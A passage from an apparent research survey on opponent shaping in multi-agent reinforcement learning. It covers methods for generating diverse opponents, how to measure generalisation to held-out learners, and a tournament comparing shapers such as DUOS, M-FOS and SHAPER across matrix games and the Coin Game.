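### Generating opponents for agents that adapt

Two related methods generate opponents for agents that must adapt to new players. Neither trains shapers, but unlike the PSRO loop, both have the goal of making the opponents different from each other.

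Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E* (short for Learning to Exploit), train a base policy that can exploit a new opponent after a few gradient steps. The method looks for opponents that remain difficult after the policy has adapted. If $B$ is the base policy, $O$ an opponent and $R$ the base policy's payoff, a hard opponent solves

$$\min_O\;R(B_O,O),\qquad B_O=B+\alpha\,\nabla_B R(B,O)$$

where $B_O$ is the base policy after one gradient step against $O$. Like DUOS's exploiters, this opponent targets the way an agent changes. L2E then trains up to five opponents per round that earn well against the base policy and also play differently from each other. The difference is a statistical distance between the sequences of states and actions that the opponents produce.

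Wu and colleagues tested L2E on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, and allowed three gradient steps against each opponent. One of their baselines was MAML, a standard meta-learning method, which they trained on random or hand-written opponents. These are the average returns:

| Opponent | L2E | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.23 |
| Bets according to its hand | 0.38 | −1.42 |
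| Approximate equilibrium player | −0.03 | −0.77 |
| Can see the other player's cards | −1.15 | −2.93 |

L2E did better than MAML against every opponent except the random one. MAML's advantage there may reflect its training on random opponents. In a small soccer game, Wu and colleagues removed the two kinds of generated opponent to see what each contributed. Hard opponents made adaptation more stable, and diverse ones raised the final score.

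Wu and colleagues' experiment with rock-paper-scissors shows a drawback of becoming too hard to exploit. Their base policy ended up close to, but not exactly at, the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time. When they started from the exact equilibrium instead, the policy took much longer to learn to exploit an opponent that always played rock. DUOS faces a similar trade-off in matching pennies, where equilibrium play wins nothing from a naive learner.

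Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, generate opponents separately from the agent that will face them. They train six policies against each other and repeatedly replace the weakest with a copy of the strongest. This makes the opponents stronger but could also make them alike. A second network therefore tries to identify which policy, $k$, produced the observations and actions so far, $h_t$, and each policy receives a bonus at every step:

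$$\log q(k\mid h_t)-\log q(k\mid h_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct policy. The bonus rewards a policy for behaving in a way that sets it apart from the other five.

After 25 rounds, this produces 150 opponents. Jing and colleagues rank them by how much each earns against an approximate best response to it, then keep 30 at equal intervals from weakest to strongest. The agent therefore still practises against weak opponents, whereas Lee and colleagues' formula favours the exploiters that do the most damage.

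Jing and colleagues tested several opponent-modelling methods on unseen opponents of three strengths. In a predator-prey game and the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, most methods performed better on average after training on the generated opponents than after training on hand-written scripts or opponents from self-play. The methods also generally did worse when the researchers removed either the pressure for generated opponents to be strong or the bonus for being different. They do not name their third game, the only one with mixed motives, among the clearest examples.

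None of the unseen opponents in these two papers learns. L2E's poker opponents follow fixed strategies, and its generated opponents do not change while the base policy adapts to them. Jing and colleagues switch to a new test opponent every ten episodes, but the agent cannot influence the switch. They acknowledge that their agents may struggle against opponents that keep learning, and leave generating such opponents to future work.

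### Searching for harder learning rules

The same kind of search could generate learning rules instead of policies, to prepare a shaper for unfamiliar learners. It could vary the step size, the optimiser or how long a co-player waits before it starts learning. DUOS's training varies the step size and the waiting time, but it draws them at random instead of searching for values that the shaper handles badly.

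Such a search would need a suitable measure of difficulty. If it looked for learners that leave the shaper with the lowest payoff, it would find co-players that no shaper can influence, such as the near-constant defector. A better measure is the shortfall from a matched shaper. In the previous section's notation, the search would look for

$$\max_c\;\big[J_c(\omega_c)-J_c(\omega)\big]$$

The shortfall is close to zero for the near-constant defector as long as the shaper defects too. It is large for a learner that a specialist could steer but the current shaper can't. However, measuring it requires training a matched shaper for every candidate learner. A version that needs less compute could train matched shapers for a few widely spaced step sizes, find where the shortfall is largest and add more learners with that step size to the population.

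## Designing a test on held-out learners

Comparing a finished shaper with a matched one also shows whether the finished shaper transfers. A score against an unfamiliar learner means little without this comparison. In the prisoner's dilemma, 2.9 points per round might be close to the most that any shaper could get from that learner, or far below it. Most published scores don't have this problem because they were measured against the learners that the shaper trained against, or fresh copies of them.

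### What earlier tests held out

The best-known scores for a meta-learned shaper come from the tables in which Lu and colleagues compared M-FOS with other methods. The algorithms "train against each other" in every pairing, so the M-FOS row lists scores from several shapers, not from one agent that met each opponent in turn. In the prisoner's dilemma, one shaper had trained against the naive learner, another against LOLA and a third against M-MAML, a method that meta-learns its starting policy and then updates it as a naive learner would.

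To measure transfer, Lu and colleagues would have had to play each of these shapers against the other two opponents without further training. Their results fill only the diagonal of the table that such a test would produce:

| M-FOS trained against | Score against naive learner | Score against LOLA | Score against M-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | – | – |
| LOLA | – | −0.73 | – |
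| M-MAML | – | – | −0.67 |

The six empty cells would test different things. Swapping M-MAML for the naive learner, or the reverse, mainly tests new starting policies, because both use the same update but M-MAML usually starts close to tit-for-tat and the naive learner starts at random. Swapping either of them for LOLA changes the learning rule.

Researchers still use matched tests, in which a shaper faces the same opponent, or the same kind of opponent, as in training. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, each pair of agents trains together, then plays another 100 games as a test. In their main tests of SHAPER, Khan and colleagues likewise used only the kind of naive learner it had trained against.

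*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023), which extended SHAPER to games with three to five players, uses the phrase "unseen co-players" once, in a figure caption, where "unseen" appears to mean only that the co-players have new starting policies. The only co-players it describes for a single shaper are naive learners with recurrent networks, which all use PPO with one list of settings and get new starting weights at the beginning of each lifetime. The paper describes no second learning rule and no range of step sizes.

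The study does show that a single SHAPER exploited its co-players in all the three-player games but had mixed success with more players. It struggled most in versions of Stag Hunt and the tragedy of the commons where cooperation is rewarded only if a majority of players cooperate. When Souly and colleagues put several SHAPER agents in one game, those agents had trained as a group and never met members of other groups, so their co-players were familiar too.

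Group size can also change a game's difficulty. In the tragedy of the commons, at least three players had to cooperate in both the four-player and the five-player version. Players who choose at random meet this threshold 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% in a group of five. If a shaper trained with four players did well with five, the easier game might be the reason.

### Setting up the test

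*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a benchmark for multi-agent learning, separates what is new in a test from what is familiar. The agents under test play alongside a background population that they did not meet in training, in an environment that they already know. A test of a shaper needs the same separation, and it also has to specify how the co-players learn. It could proceed as follows:

1. List the learning rules, step sizes, starting policies, architectures and match formats in the training population, and state which of these the test changes.
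2. Freeze the weights that meta-training adjusted. Leave running anything that normally changes during a lifetime, such as SHAPER's hidden state or DUOS's inner network, because the shaper adapts through these.
3. Check that the new learner can learn the game when it faces a competent player that isn't a shaper.
4. Change one property of the learner at a time.
5. Repeat the test with shapers from several training runs that used different random seeds.
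6. Record both players' average payoffs over the whole lifetime, as well as in the last match.

The third step comes from a problem that Khan and colleagues found in the Coin Game. Late in meta-training, a newly initialised co-player faces an agent that has played the game many times. That agent could pick up every coin before the newcomer reached any, leaving the newcomer almost nothing to learn from. The agent then scored highly because the co-player had failed to learn, not because the agent had steered it. Khan and colleagues solved this by centring each player's view of the grid on that player. They then confirmed that a new learner came to collect about as many coins as a competent opponent. An unfamiliar learner needs its own check, since a different algorithm or network might fail to learn where the original one succeeded.

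Changing one property of the learner at a time takes some care. Suppose we trained a shaper against naive learners that use exact gradients and want to test it against a PPO learner with a neural network. We could first replace the exact gradients with estimates from sampled play, then switch to PPO, and then add the network. Each change may also alter how fast the learner learns. To limit this, we could adjust the step size so that every version takes about the same number of matches to learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

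The DUOS test with a faster naive learner also shortens lifetimes, from the 100 matches used in training to 50. The shorter lifetime probably matters less than the change in speed, since training already gave extra weight to the early matches.

Several training runs are necessary because the same training procedure can produce very different shapers. When Lee and colleagues trained three pairs of M-FOS agents with the self-play schedule in the Coin Game, the average total payoffs were 29.95, 25.98 and −3.48. Playing more lifetimes with one pair would make that pair's score more precise but not show how much the pairs differ.

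The co-player's payoff matters because different outcomes can give the shaper the same payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper averages 3 points per round if both players always cooperate, but also if it always defects and the co-player cooperates half the time. The co-player averages 3 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

### The generalisation gap

The shortfall that could guide a search for harder learning rules also measures transfer. This generalisation gap is the matched shaper's payoff minus the tested shaper's payoff against the same learner $c$:

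$$G(c)=J_c(\omega_c)-J_c(\omega)$$

where $\omega$ now stands for the frozen parameters of the tested shaper and $\omega_c$ for those of a shaper trained against $c$. The two shapers should have the same design and training budget, so that they differ only in their training co-players.

The gap is the difference between the shaper's test score and the score of a shaper trained for the test conditions. The drop from the shaper's training score to its test score also depends on how much any shaper can earn in the new conditions. When Lee and colleagues moved SHAPER to a shorter format, its score dropped by 0.96, but the gap was only 0.30 because models retrained for that format also scored lower. A new learner can also change how much any shaper can earn, because it may be harder or easier to shape.

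This example uses invented numbers for two held-out learners in the prisoner's dilemma. The last payoff column shows what a naive learner earns when it takes the shaper's place against the same co-player.

| Held-out learner | Matched shaper | Tested shaper | Naive learner in the shaper's place | Generalisation gap | Gain over naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
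| B | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The gap between the tested shaper and a matched shaper is smaller against learner B (0.1 points) than against learner A (0.7 points), but this doesn't show that the tested shaper transfers better to B. B hardly responds to shaping, so even a matched shaper gains only 0.1 points over a naive learner, and the tested shaper gains nothing. Against A, a matched shaper gains 2.4 points over a naive learner and the tested shaper gains 1.7, or about 71% as much. If the tested shaper had earned less than the naive learner, transferring it would have done harm.

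The scores for A are averages over training runs. Suppose five runs of the tested shaper scored 2.6, 2.7, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1, and five runs of the matched shaper scored 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two averages is then about 0.4 to 1.0. Five runs are enough here to show a gap, but not to measure it precisely.

### When the matched score is uncertain

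The definition treats the matched shaper as a fixed standard, but training may not find the best strategy even against a known learner. When trained against LOLA with PPO, M-FOS roughly matched its score (−1.03 to LOLA's −1.02), but when trained with a genetic algorithm, it exploited LOLA (−0.73 to −2.09).

Suppose a shaper that had never trained against LOLA scored −0.90 against it (an invented figure). Its gap would be −0.13 relative to the PPO version of M-FOS, as though the lack of training against LOLA had helped, but 0.17 relative to the other version. The comparison with a naive learner is steadier because it doesn't depend on training a matched shaper. A naive learner averages −1.52 against LOLA in Lu and colleagues' tables, so the held-out shaper would gain 0.62 whichever optimiser they had used for M-FOS.

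The genetic algorithm did better against LOLA and M-MAML, while PPO did better against the naive learner, so researchers can't settle on the better optimiser in advance. Lu and colleagues reported the better result for each pairing. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much a matched shaper can earn, but picking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate it. One remedy is to choose the optimiser on one set of lifetimes and measure the score on another. The tested shaper should also have the same choice of optimisers, or the gap between the two shapers will include the benefit of the matched shaper's second attempt.

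Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, but their tables give a single number per player with no measure of spread. The tables therefore show that the two optimisers led to different results, but not how much results varied between runs with the same optimiser.

### Steering, or just a good final strategy

A high payoff against a held-out learner doesn't prove that the shaper steered it. The shaper may simply have ended up with a strategy that would have done well against that learner from the start. Lee and colleagues tested this with the control described in the first section, in which DUOS used its final policy from the first match. Here are the averages for this frozen-policy control over five training seeds, with 128 lifetimes each:

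| Measure | DUOS's policy changes | Final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff per round in the last match | 4.387 | 1.371 |
| DUOS's payoff per round over the lifetime | 3.961 | 1.421 |
| Learner's payoff per round over the lifetime | 0.900 | 1.145 |

DUOS's final policy mostly defects, which scores well only because earlier policies have made the learner cooperative. This steering also lowered the learner's score by 0.245 points per round, to less than it could have scored by always defecting. This naive learner was faster than any in training, so the control is direct evidence that DUOS can steer a held-out learner, although this one differs from DUOS's training partners mainly in speed.

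The control is harder to interpret when freezing the policy makes no difference. A fixed extortionate policy can steer a held-out learner through incentives, so a shaper that ended with such a policy might get just as much cooperation by using it throughout. Or the held-out learner might cooperate with almost anyone. Putting a naive learner in the shaper's place helps to distinguish these cases. If the held-out learner cooperates with the fixed policy but not with the naive learner, the fixed policy is probably steering it.

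Khan and colleagues used another fixed policy to check whether experience alone could explain SHAPER's results. They trained two naive learners together, froze one of them and trained a new naive learner against it. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, the frozen agent earned 6.33 points per match and the new learner 6.96. SHAPER and its co-player each earned more than 21, so experience alone does not explain SHAPER's results.

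Neither control shows whether a shaper responds to the particular learner it faces. To test this, we could record the sequence of policies the shaper used against one learner, then play the same sequence against a learner with a different step size. If the recording did as well against the new learner as the live shaper, the shaper might be following something like the fixed schedule in the earlier example with three step sizes. If the live shaper did much better, it must be adjusting to what the new learner does. This test matters most for transfer to learners that learn at an unfamiliar speed.

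### Winning a pairing and earning a high payoff

The generalisation gap compares a shaper's own payoffs under two strategies, not its margins over the co-player. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that always defects never scores less than its co-player, because in each round it either gets 5 points while the co-player gets 0, or both get 1. Over 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, it wins by 1.20 to 0.95 points per round. A player that always cooperates only draws with tit-for-tat, but earns 3 points per round. If the matched strategy were to cooperate and the tested shaper always defected, the gap in payoffs would be 1.80. A gap calculated from margins would be −0.25, which would make the tested shaper look better than the matched strategy.

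A method can also score highest overall without outscoring most of its opponents. Lee and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat won Robert Axelrod's tournaments on total score without outscoring any single opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma tournament, DUOS had the highest average payoff although it lost six of its eight pairings.

In Stag Hunt, a player can outscore its co-player only by hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and both then score less than if they had hunted stag together. Lee and colleagues tested two versions of DUOS against M-FOS in this game. The version trained on the prisoner's dilemma earned 3.706 points per round and beat M-FOS by 0.141. The version trained on Stag Hunt earned more, 3.930, but beat M-FOS by only 0.024.

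## How trained shapers scored against unfamiliar algorithms

Tests of meta-learned shapers against held-out learners are rare. Lee and colleagues evaluated DUOS in the broadest test, a tournament that included several learning algorithms no shaper had trained against. Two earlier papers report narrower tests.

### Earlier tests

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meta-MAPG, which meta-learns a starting policy. In each lifetime, the agent improves this policy by gradient steps while the co-player does the same with its own. Meta-training selects the starting policy for the reward it earns over all these steps, accounting for its effect on the co-player's learning, which an older method, Meta-PG, leaves out.

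In the prisoner's dilemma, both methods trained against co-players that started out either fairly cooperative or fairly uncooperative. Kim and colleagues then drew the co-players' starting policies from a very different distribution. Meta-MAPG's total reward over a lifetime fell from 13.77 to 11.12, while Meta-PG's rose from 6.13 to 7.60, so Meta-MAPG's lead shrank by more than half. Meta-MAPG's drop can't be explained simply by harder co-players, since Meta-PG earned more from them. The co-players still learned by policy gradient, so this tested new starting policies, not a new learning rule.

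A second test used a simulated running robot, with one agent controlling the front leg and the other the back leg. The co-players had already learned to run in the wrong direction, and the test co-players differed clearly in skill from the training ones. Meta-MAPG and Meta-PG did about equally well. Because the two agents shared a reward, the co-player's own learning already helped the agent, so shaping could add little.

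Khan and colleagues tested SHAPER against other shapers in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, after each had trained only against naive learners. SHAPER had earned 22.44 per match against a naive learner, but it earned 7.32 against M-FOS, which earned 5.08. Two naive learners that train together get 5.56 each, so neither shaper did much better than an agent that doesn't shape. But against the Good Shepherd, SHAPER earned 28.61 and its co-player 20.23. So a shaper's score against a naive learner was a poor predictor of its score against other shapers.

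### The tournament

Lee and colleagues ran one tournament for each of five games. In the matrix games, a lifetime consisted of 50 matches of 20 rounds, and each pairing played 128 lifetimes for every pair of training seeds. An agent's score is its average payoff per round, weighting all opponents equally and excluding self-play.

Nine agents entered the prisoner's dilemma. Five are meta-learned shapers, and the other four use learning rules that people designed:

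| Entrant | Co-players in meta-training | What it receives during play |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | The tournament's own naive learner | Both players' policies |
| M-FOS without access to policies | The same naive learner | Its own policy and the last match's moves |
| SHAPER | Naive learners that learn from sampled play | Its own view of every round |
| COALA-PG | Ten naive learners with recurrent networks | Its own view of every round |
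| DUOS | Mixture of learners, fixed strategies, exploiters and copies of itself | A summary of the last match, its own policy and its own payoffs |
| LOLA | None | The last match's moves and both players' payoff tables |
| POLA | None | The same as LOLA |
| Reciprocator | None | The co-player's policy and payoff table, plus practice matches |
| Naive learner | None | The co-player's policy |

LOLA and POLA both estimate the co-player's policy from its moves and assume that the co-player learns naively. Zhao and colleagues developed POLA to make LOLA's updates depend less on how a policy is encoded. Reciprocator gives itself an extra reward tied to the co-player's returns. Before each update, it plays 2,048 practice matches that don't count towards its score.

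### Scores in the prisoner's dilemma

All five shapers earned much less from the other entrants than from the naive learner. The averages in the last column come from the individual pairings that Lee and colleagues published:

| Shaper | Payoff against the naive learner | Average payoff against the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 1.93 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.63 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.72 |
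| M-FOS without access to policies | 3.13 | 1.53 |
| COALA-PG | 2.02 | 1.47 |

Part of this drop was unavoidable. Two players can earn at most 6 points per round between them, so they can't both earn 3.88. Most of the seven opponents were also trying to shape their co-player, which makes them harder to exploit than a naive learner. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the shapers lost because the learners were unfamiliar. Measuring that would require shapers trained against these opponents, and Lee and colleagues did not train any.

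The tournament does provide the other comparison from the previous section, which is what a naive learner earns in the shaper's place. LOLA, POLA and Reciprocator are the best opponents for this purpose because they keep learning and none of the shapers had trained against them:

| Agent | Against LOLA | Against POLA | Against Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 2.60 | 1.26 | 1.93 |
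| DUOS | 2.58 | 1.28 | 2.53 |
| M-FOS | 1.66 | 1.43 | 2.61 |
| SHAPER | 1.92 | 1.61 | 2.39 |
| M-FOS without access to policies | 1.36 | 1.11 | 2.45 |
| COALA-PG | 1.46 | 1.36 | 2.18 |

Against LOLA, four of the shapers would have earned more by learning naively. M-FOS earned 0.94 points per round less than the naive learner did. LOLA also earned less against M-FOS (1.53) than against the naive learner (2.90). The naive learner and LOLA mostly cooperated, whereas M-FOS and LOLA mostly defected.

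M-FOS's unfamiliarity with LOLA is only one possible cause, because LOLA's model of M-FOS was also inaccurate. LOLA assumes that its co-player takes naive learning steps of a certain size, which in this tournament exactly matched the naive learner's. M-FOS can replace its whole policy after any match, so LOLA's predictions about it would often have been wrong.

Lu and colleagues' M-FOS agents provide the closest thing to a matched score. They trained directly against LOLA and scored about as much as full cooperation would yield, or more. If the same were possible here, a matched M-FOS could score about 3 points per round, and the generalisation gap would be well over 1 point. This is only a rough guide, because Lu and colleagues used different payoffs and a version of LOLA that knew its co-player's policy.

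DUOS cooperated with LOLA about as well as the naive learner did, so the result shows that DUOS did no harm, but not that it shaped LOLA. DUOS may have learned to cooperate from self-play or from practising against tit-for-tat. Its policy also changes gradually, which may make it easier for LOLA to predict.

The shapers' results against POLA look slightly better, but for a different reason. POLA exploited the naive learner, earning 3.75 to the learner's 1.26. Against M-FOS, POLA earned only 1.36, while M-FOS earned 1.43. M-FOS did better than the naive learner because it was harder to exploit, and there is little sign that it steered POLA towards cooperation.

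Reciprocator provides the best evidence of transfer. All five shapers earned more against it than the naive learner did, by between 0.25 and 0.68 points per round. Reciprocator also earned more against M-FOS (1.55) and DUOS (1.82) than against the naive learner (1.08), so the shapers did not simply take more from it. Reciprocator may have caused some of the extra cooperation, because it is also designed to influence its co-player. A frozen-policy control would help separate the two effects, but Lee and colleagues ran that control only against the naive learner.

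### Scores in the other games

M-FOS shows the same pattern even more clearly in matching pennies, where it won 0.47 points per round from the naive learner, more than any other entrant, but lost an average of 0.08 to the other five. SHAPER won only 0.13 from the naive learner but gained an average of 0.12 against the rest, including 0.35 against M-FOS.

In Stag Hunt, M-FOS scored 3.93 against the naive learner and averaged 3.62 against the other five opponents. The drop is small because hunting stag scores well with nearly all of them, so its size reflects the game more than M-FOS's ability to influence unfamiliar learners.

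The Coin Game included an accidental test of M-FOS and SHAPER against a new learning rule. Both had trained against PPO learners, but DUOS behaved like an ordinary policy-gradient learner in this game. Against DUOS, M-FOS earned 0.097 points per step and SHAPER earned 0.127, while a PPO learner earned −0.216.

Both shapers started each lifetime knowing how to play, while DUOS and the PPO learner had to learn the game from scratch in 16 episodes. A shaper could therefore have scored well just by reaching the coins first, so the apparent transfer may not come from shaping. To rule this out, the researchers could enter an experienced agent that doesn't shape, like the frozen naive learner that Khan and colleagues used as a control.

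### Changes of speed

The results are more encouraging in a narrower test, where the learner follows a familiar rule at an unfamiliar speed. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS faced a naive learner with a step size of 25, faster than any in its training, and the frozen-policy control confirmed that DUOS steered it. DUOS also scored slightly higher against this learner than M-FOS, which had trained on it, so the unfamiliar speed did not visibly lower DUOS's score.

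Training on a range of speeds may not have been necessary. Before the exploiter stage, DUOS had trained only against naive learners with a step size of 3, yet its tournament score was 0.02 lower than the final version's. If the earlier version had ended up in mutual defection with the fast naive learner, its score would have dropped by about 0.37, unless it had done much better against other opponents. This is only an inference, because Lee and colleagues don't report the earlier version's payoff against the naive learner.

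The tournament also included no naive learner slower than those in DUOS's training. A faster learner becomes cooperative sooner, which leaves more matches in which to exploit it, but one with a step size of 0.1 might hardly change in 50 matches.

A high score at a new learning speed is not enough to establish transfer. In matching pennies, M-FOS won 0.19 points per round from a naive learner with the step size used in training, and in the tournament it won 0.47 from a naive learner ten times as fast. The faster learner was evidently easier to exploit, although the shorter tournament lifetimes may also have affected the score. A shaper trained against the faster learner might have won more than 0.47, in which case M-FOS would have a generalisation gap despite its improved score.

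### Changes of format

As described earlier, SHAPER's score fell sharply in the tournament's shorter format, and retraining recovered less than a third of the loss.

The retrained models then played the tournament's naive learner, which follows exact gradients. SHAPER's usual training partner, Khan and colleagues' naive learner, uses PPO and learns from sampled play. In the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned 3.53 against the tournament's learner, more than the 2.97 it had averaged when Lee and colleagues checked their reproduction. In matching pennies it did worse, earning 0.13 in the tournament compared with more than 0.7 in the check.

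The checks and the tournament used the same format, so the most likely explanation is that the checks used SHAPER's training partner. If so, SHAPER did well against the new learning rule in one game and badly in the other. A higher score was certainly possible in matching pennies. A version of M-FOS that, like SHAPER, could not see its opponent's policy scored 0.40 against the same naive learner.

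DUOS averaged 1.95 in the prisoner's dilemma over lifetimes of 10 matches, compared with 2.18 over 50 matches, and ranked first at both lengths. It had trained on lifetimes of 100 matches, but with extra weight on the early ones. Part of the difference would remain for a shaper trained on 10-match lifetimes, because most learners need time to reach a good outcome.

COALA-PG faced the largest combination of changes. It had trained on lifetimes of 20 matches and 200 rounds, but its memory had to cover 1,000 rounds in the tournament. Its training partners also had recurrent networks and learned from sampled play. Their learning rate of 0.005 applied to network weights, so it can't be compared directly with a step size of 25 on the log-odds of cooperating.

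COALA-PG scored 2.02 against the naive learner, which scored 1.93. This is well below M-FOS's 3.88, but two naive learners playing each other score only a little more than 1 point each. COALA-PG therefore seems to have made its co-player more cooperative without exploiting it.

The longer lifetime could explain this. Meulemans and colleagues found that their shaper kept a naive learner from defecting much in the early matches, then exploited it towards the end of the lifetime. A shaper that had learned to time this for a 20-match lifetime might exploit the learner too soon in a lifetime of 50 matches. The learner's speed, its network or errors in Lee and colleagues' reconstruction of COALA-PG could equally be responsible. To find out, Lee and colleagues could first test COALA-PG against its original training partner in the tournament format, then change that partner one property at a time.

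### Collisions in Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers get nothing if both go straight. M-FOS and SHAPER trained on this game against naive learners, which learned to swerve. In the tournament, each went straight against the naive learner and earned about 3.9 points per round, close to the maximum of 4.

M-FOS earned 0.06 points per round and SHAPER earned 0.26 when they played each other. A round without a crash gives the two players at least 5 points between them, so they must have crashed in about 94% of rounds. M-FOS could have earned nearly 1 point per round by always swerving. The naive learner almost always swerved and earned 0.98 against each shaper.

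These payoffs show how training against one kind of learner can produce a strategy that is harmful against another:

| Agent | Against the naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Average over all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 3.91 | 0.38 | – | 0.06 | 1.34 |
| SHAPER | 3.92 | 0.23 | 0.26 | – | 1.35 |
| DUOS | 3.51 | 2.44 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.52 |
| Naive learner | – | 2.34 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.53 |

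The naive learner finished second of seven, ahead of all three shapers. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. Their two scores against copies of themselves were the lowest in the field, which supports this explanation. But low scores can also occur without this kind of training. LOLA and POLA had no meta-training, and together they averaged less than half a point each.

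DUOS, by contrast, crashed because it was using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Giving way to a constant defector earns nothing in that game but 1 point in Chicken. DUOS earned 2.44 with LOLA, which also swerved often enough.

The version of DUOS trained on Chicken learned to swerve. In a tournament without SHAPER, it scored 2.11, compared with 1.81 for the version trained on the prisoner's dilemma, but it ranked third instead of first because its swerving raised M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31 and POLA's from 1.60 to 2.20. Rank is a misleading measure of transfer in Chicken because a shaper can improve its rank by crashing into its rivals.

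### How reliable the tournament is

DUOS came first in the tournament's combined ranking, with a normalised score of 0.815 to SHAPER's 0.713. That ranking includes only the four agents that entered all five games, and DUOS won just one game outright. Lee and colleagues designed both DUOS and the tournament, and their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

The ranking also depends on which algorithms are included. Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to Chicken and Stag Hunt after calculating the first scores. In Chicken, this moved DUOS from first to third. They publish both sets of results and every individual pairing, so readers can check how much each opponent affects the ranking.

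They took care over most of the baselines, setting pass marks in advance for reproducing earlier results and reporting the failures. SHAPER failed in the prisoner's dilemma, where only one of three seeds passed, so a better-trained SHAPER might score higher than 1.72 against the other entrants. M-FOS did better in the Coin Game than its original paper reports. Reciprocator failed with the formula in its paper but passed with its authors' code, which is the version they entered.

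Two other methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, failed their checks and were left out. Both shape a co-player using estimates of how much it values its actions. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it removed two learning rules that would have been quite different from those in the shapers' training.

The entrants also receive different information. M-FOS gets its co-player's policy as five probabilities. This is an advantage against the naive learner but may be a handicap against SHAPER or COALA-PG, because five probabilities can only approximate their behaviour. Its low scores against them could come from misleading inputs as well as from an unfamiliar way of learning. Misleading inputs don't explain M-FOS's poor result against LOLA, because five probabilities describe LOLA's policy exactly.

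### Diagnosing a low score

The payoffs in a pairing can show what happened, although they usually can't show why. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sum of the two players' payoffs reveals how often both defected. Mutual defection gives the pair 2 points. Every other outcome gives them 5 or 6, which is 3 or 4 more. If $S$ is the sum of their average payoffs, the share of rounds with mutual defection, $d$, must satisfy

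$$1-\frac{S-2}{3}\;\le\;d\;\le\;1-\frac{S-2}{4}$$

Applied to the tournament, this gives:

| Pairing | Sum of payoffs | Rounds with mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and M-FOS without access to policies | 2.09 | 97–98% |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 2.77 | 74–81% |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 3.19 | 60–70% |
| COALA-PG and the naive learner | 3.95 | 35–51% |
| Naive learner and LOLA | 5.50 | At most 13% |

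Two payoffs close to 1 indicate mutual defection. The shaper may still have responded sensibly, since no strategy earns more than 1 point against a co-player that always defects. The naive learner's score against the same co-player helps show whether a higher payoff was possible. The naive learner earned 2.60 against LOLA, so M-FOS could have scored higher there.

A shaper is exploited when it earns less than it could have guaranteed itself, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in matching pennies. In matching pennies, M-FOS fell well below this amount, losing 0.35 points per round to SHAPER. A shaper can also be extorted, meaning that it earns more than the guaranteed amount but its co-player gains much more. Scoring less than the co-player does not by itself show exploitation or extortion. For example, DUOS earned 1.73 and M-FOS earned 2.00, but a naive learner in DUOS's place would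 have earned only 1.08.

**A wrong speed** is a cause, so identifying it takes further tests, such as varying the step size while keeping the learning algorithm the same. If speed is the problem, the shaper's score relative to a matched shaper at each speed should recover as the step size approaches those used in training. The order of events within a lifetime can also help, as in the earlier example with three step sizes. Exploiting too early suggests the shaper expected a faster learner, and exploiting for too long suggests it expected a slower one.

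If no change to the opponent's step size restores a shaper's score, but a shaper trained against that opponent's learning rule does well, the likelier cause is that the original shaper never met the rule in training. M-FOS's result against LOLA may be such a case, since M-FOS handled a naive learner at the same nominal step size. One could test this by training M-FOS against this version of LOLA and then varying LOLA's step size. If M-FOS still ended up defecting after that training, the problem would lie with the pairing or the training method, and more varied co-players in meta-training might not help.

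## Testing on humans and language models

Every entrant in Lee and colleagues' tournament was a small program with a learning rule that researchers could write down. Nobody can write down a person's learning rule, and people may also care about more than their own score. Large language models can adapt through training, which changes their weights, or by responding to the record of earlier play in their prompt.

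### A trained mechanism and groups of people

Balaguer and colleagues, who trained the Good Shepherd, also tested their method on people, using a resource allocation game instead of the matrix games. Four participants each receive an endowment and choose what fraction of it to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6, and a fifth player, the mechanism, divides it among the four. Each participant wants to finish with as much as possible. The mechanism keeps nothing and is trained to maximise the participants' average payoff.

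If participant $i$ has endowment $e_i$ and contributes the fraction $\rho_i$, that average is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_i e_i+\frac{0.6}{4}\sum_i \rho_i e_i$$

however the mechanism divides the pool. It can therefore raise the average only by getting participants to contribute more. The human experiment used endowments of 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the average could range from 0.55 if nobody contributed to 0.88 if everyone contributed everything.

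In training, each simulated participant was represented by one number, the fraction of its endowment it contributed, which was updated for ten steps along the gradient of its own payoff. Balaguer and colleagues then recruited 236 groups of four people through crowdsourcing platforms. After a tutorial and one game with equal shares, each group played ten steps under each of two mechanisms. Some mechanisms came from training, and others divided the pool by one of four simple rules: equally, at random, in proportion to the amount each person contributed, or in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they contributed. People earned a cash bonus that grew with their total payoff.

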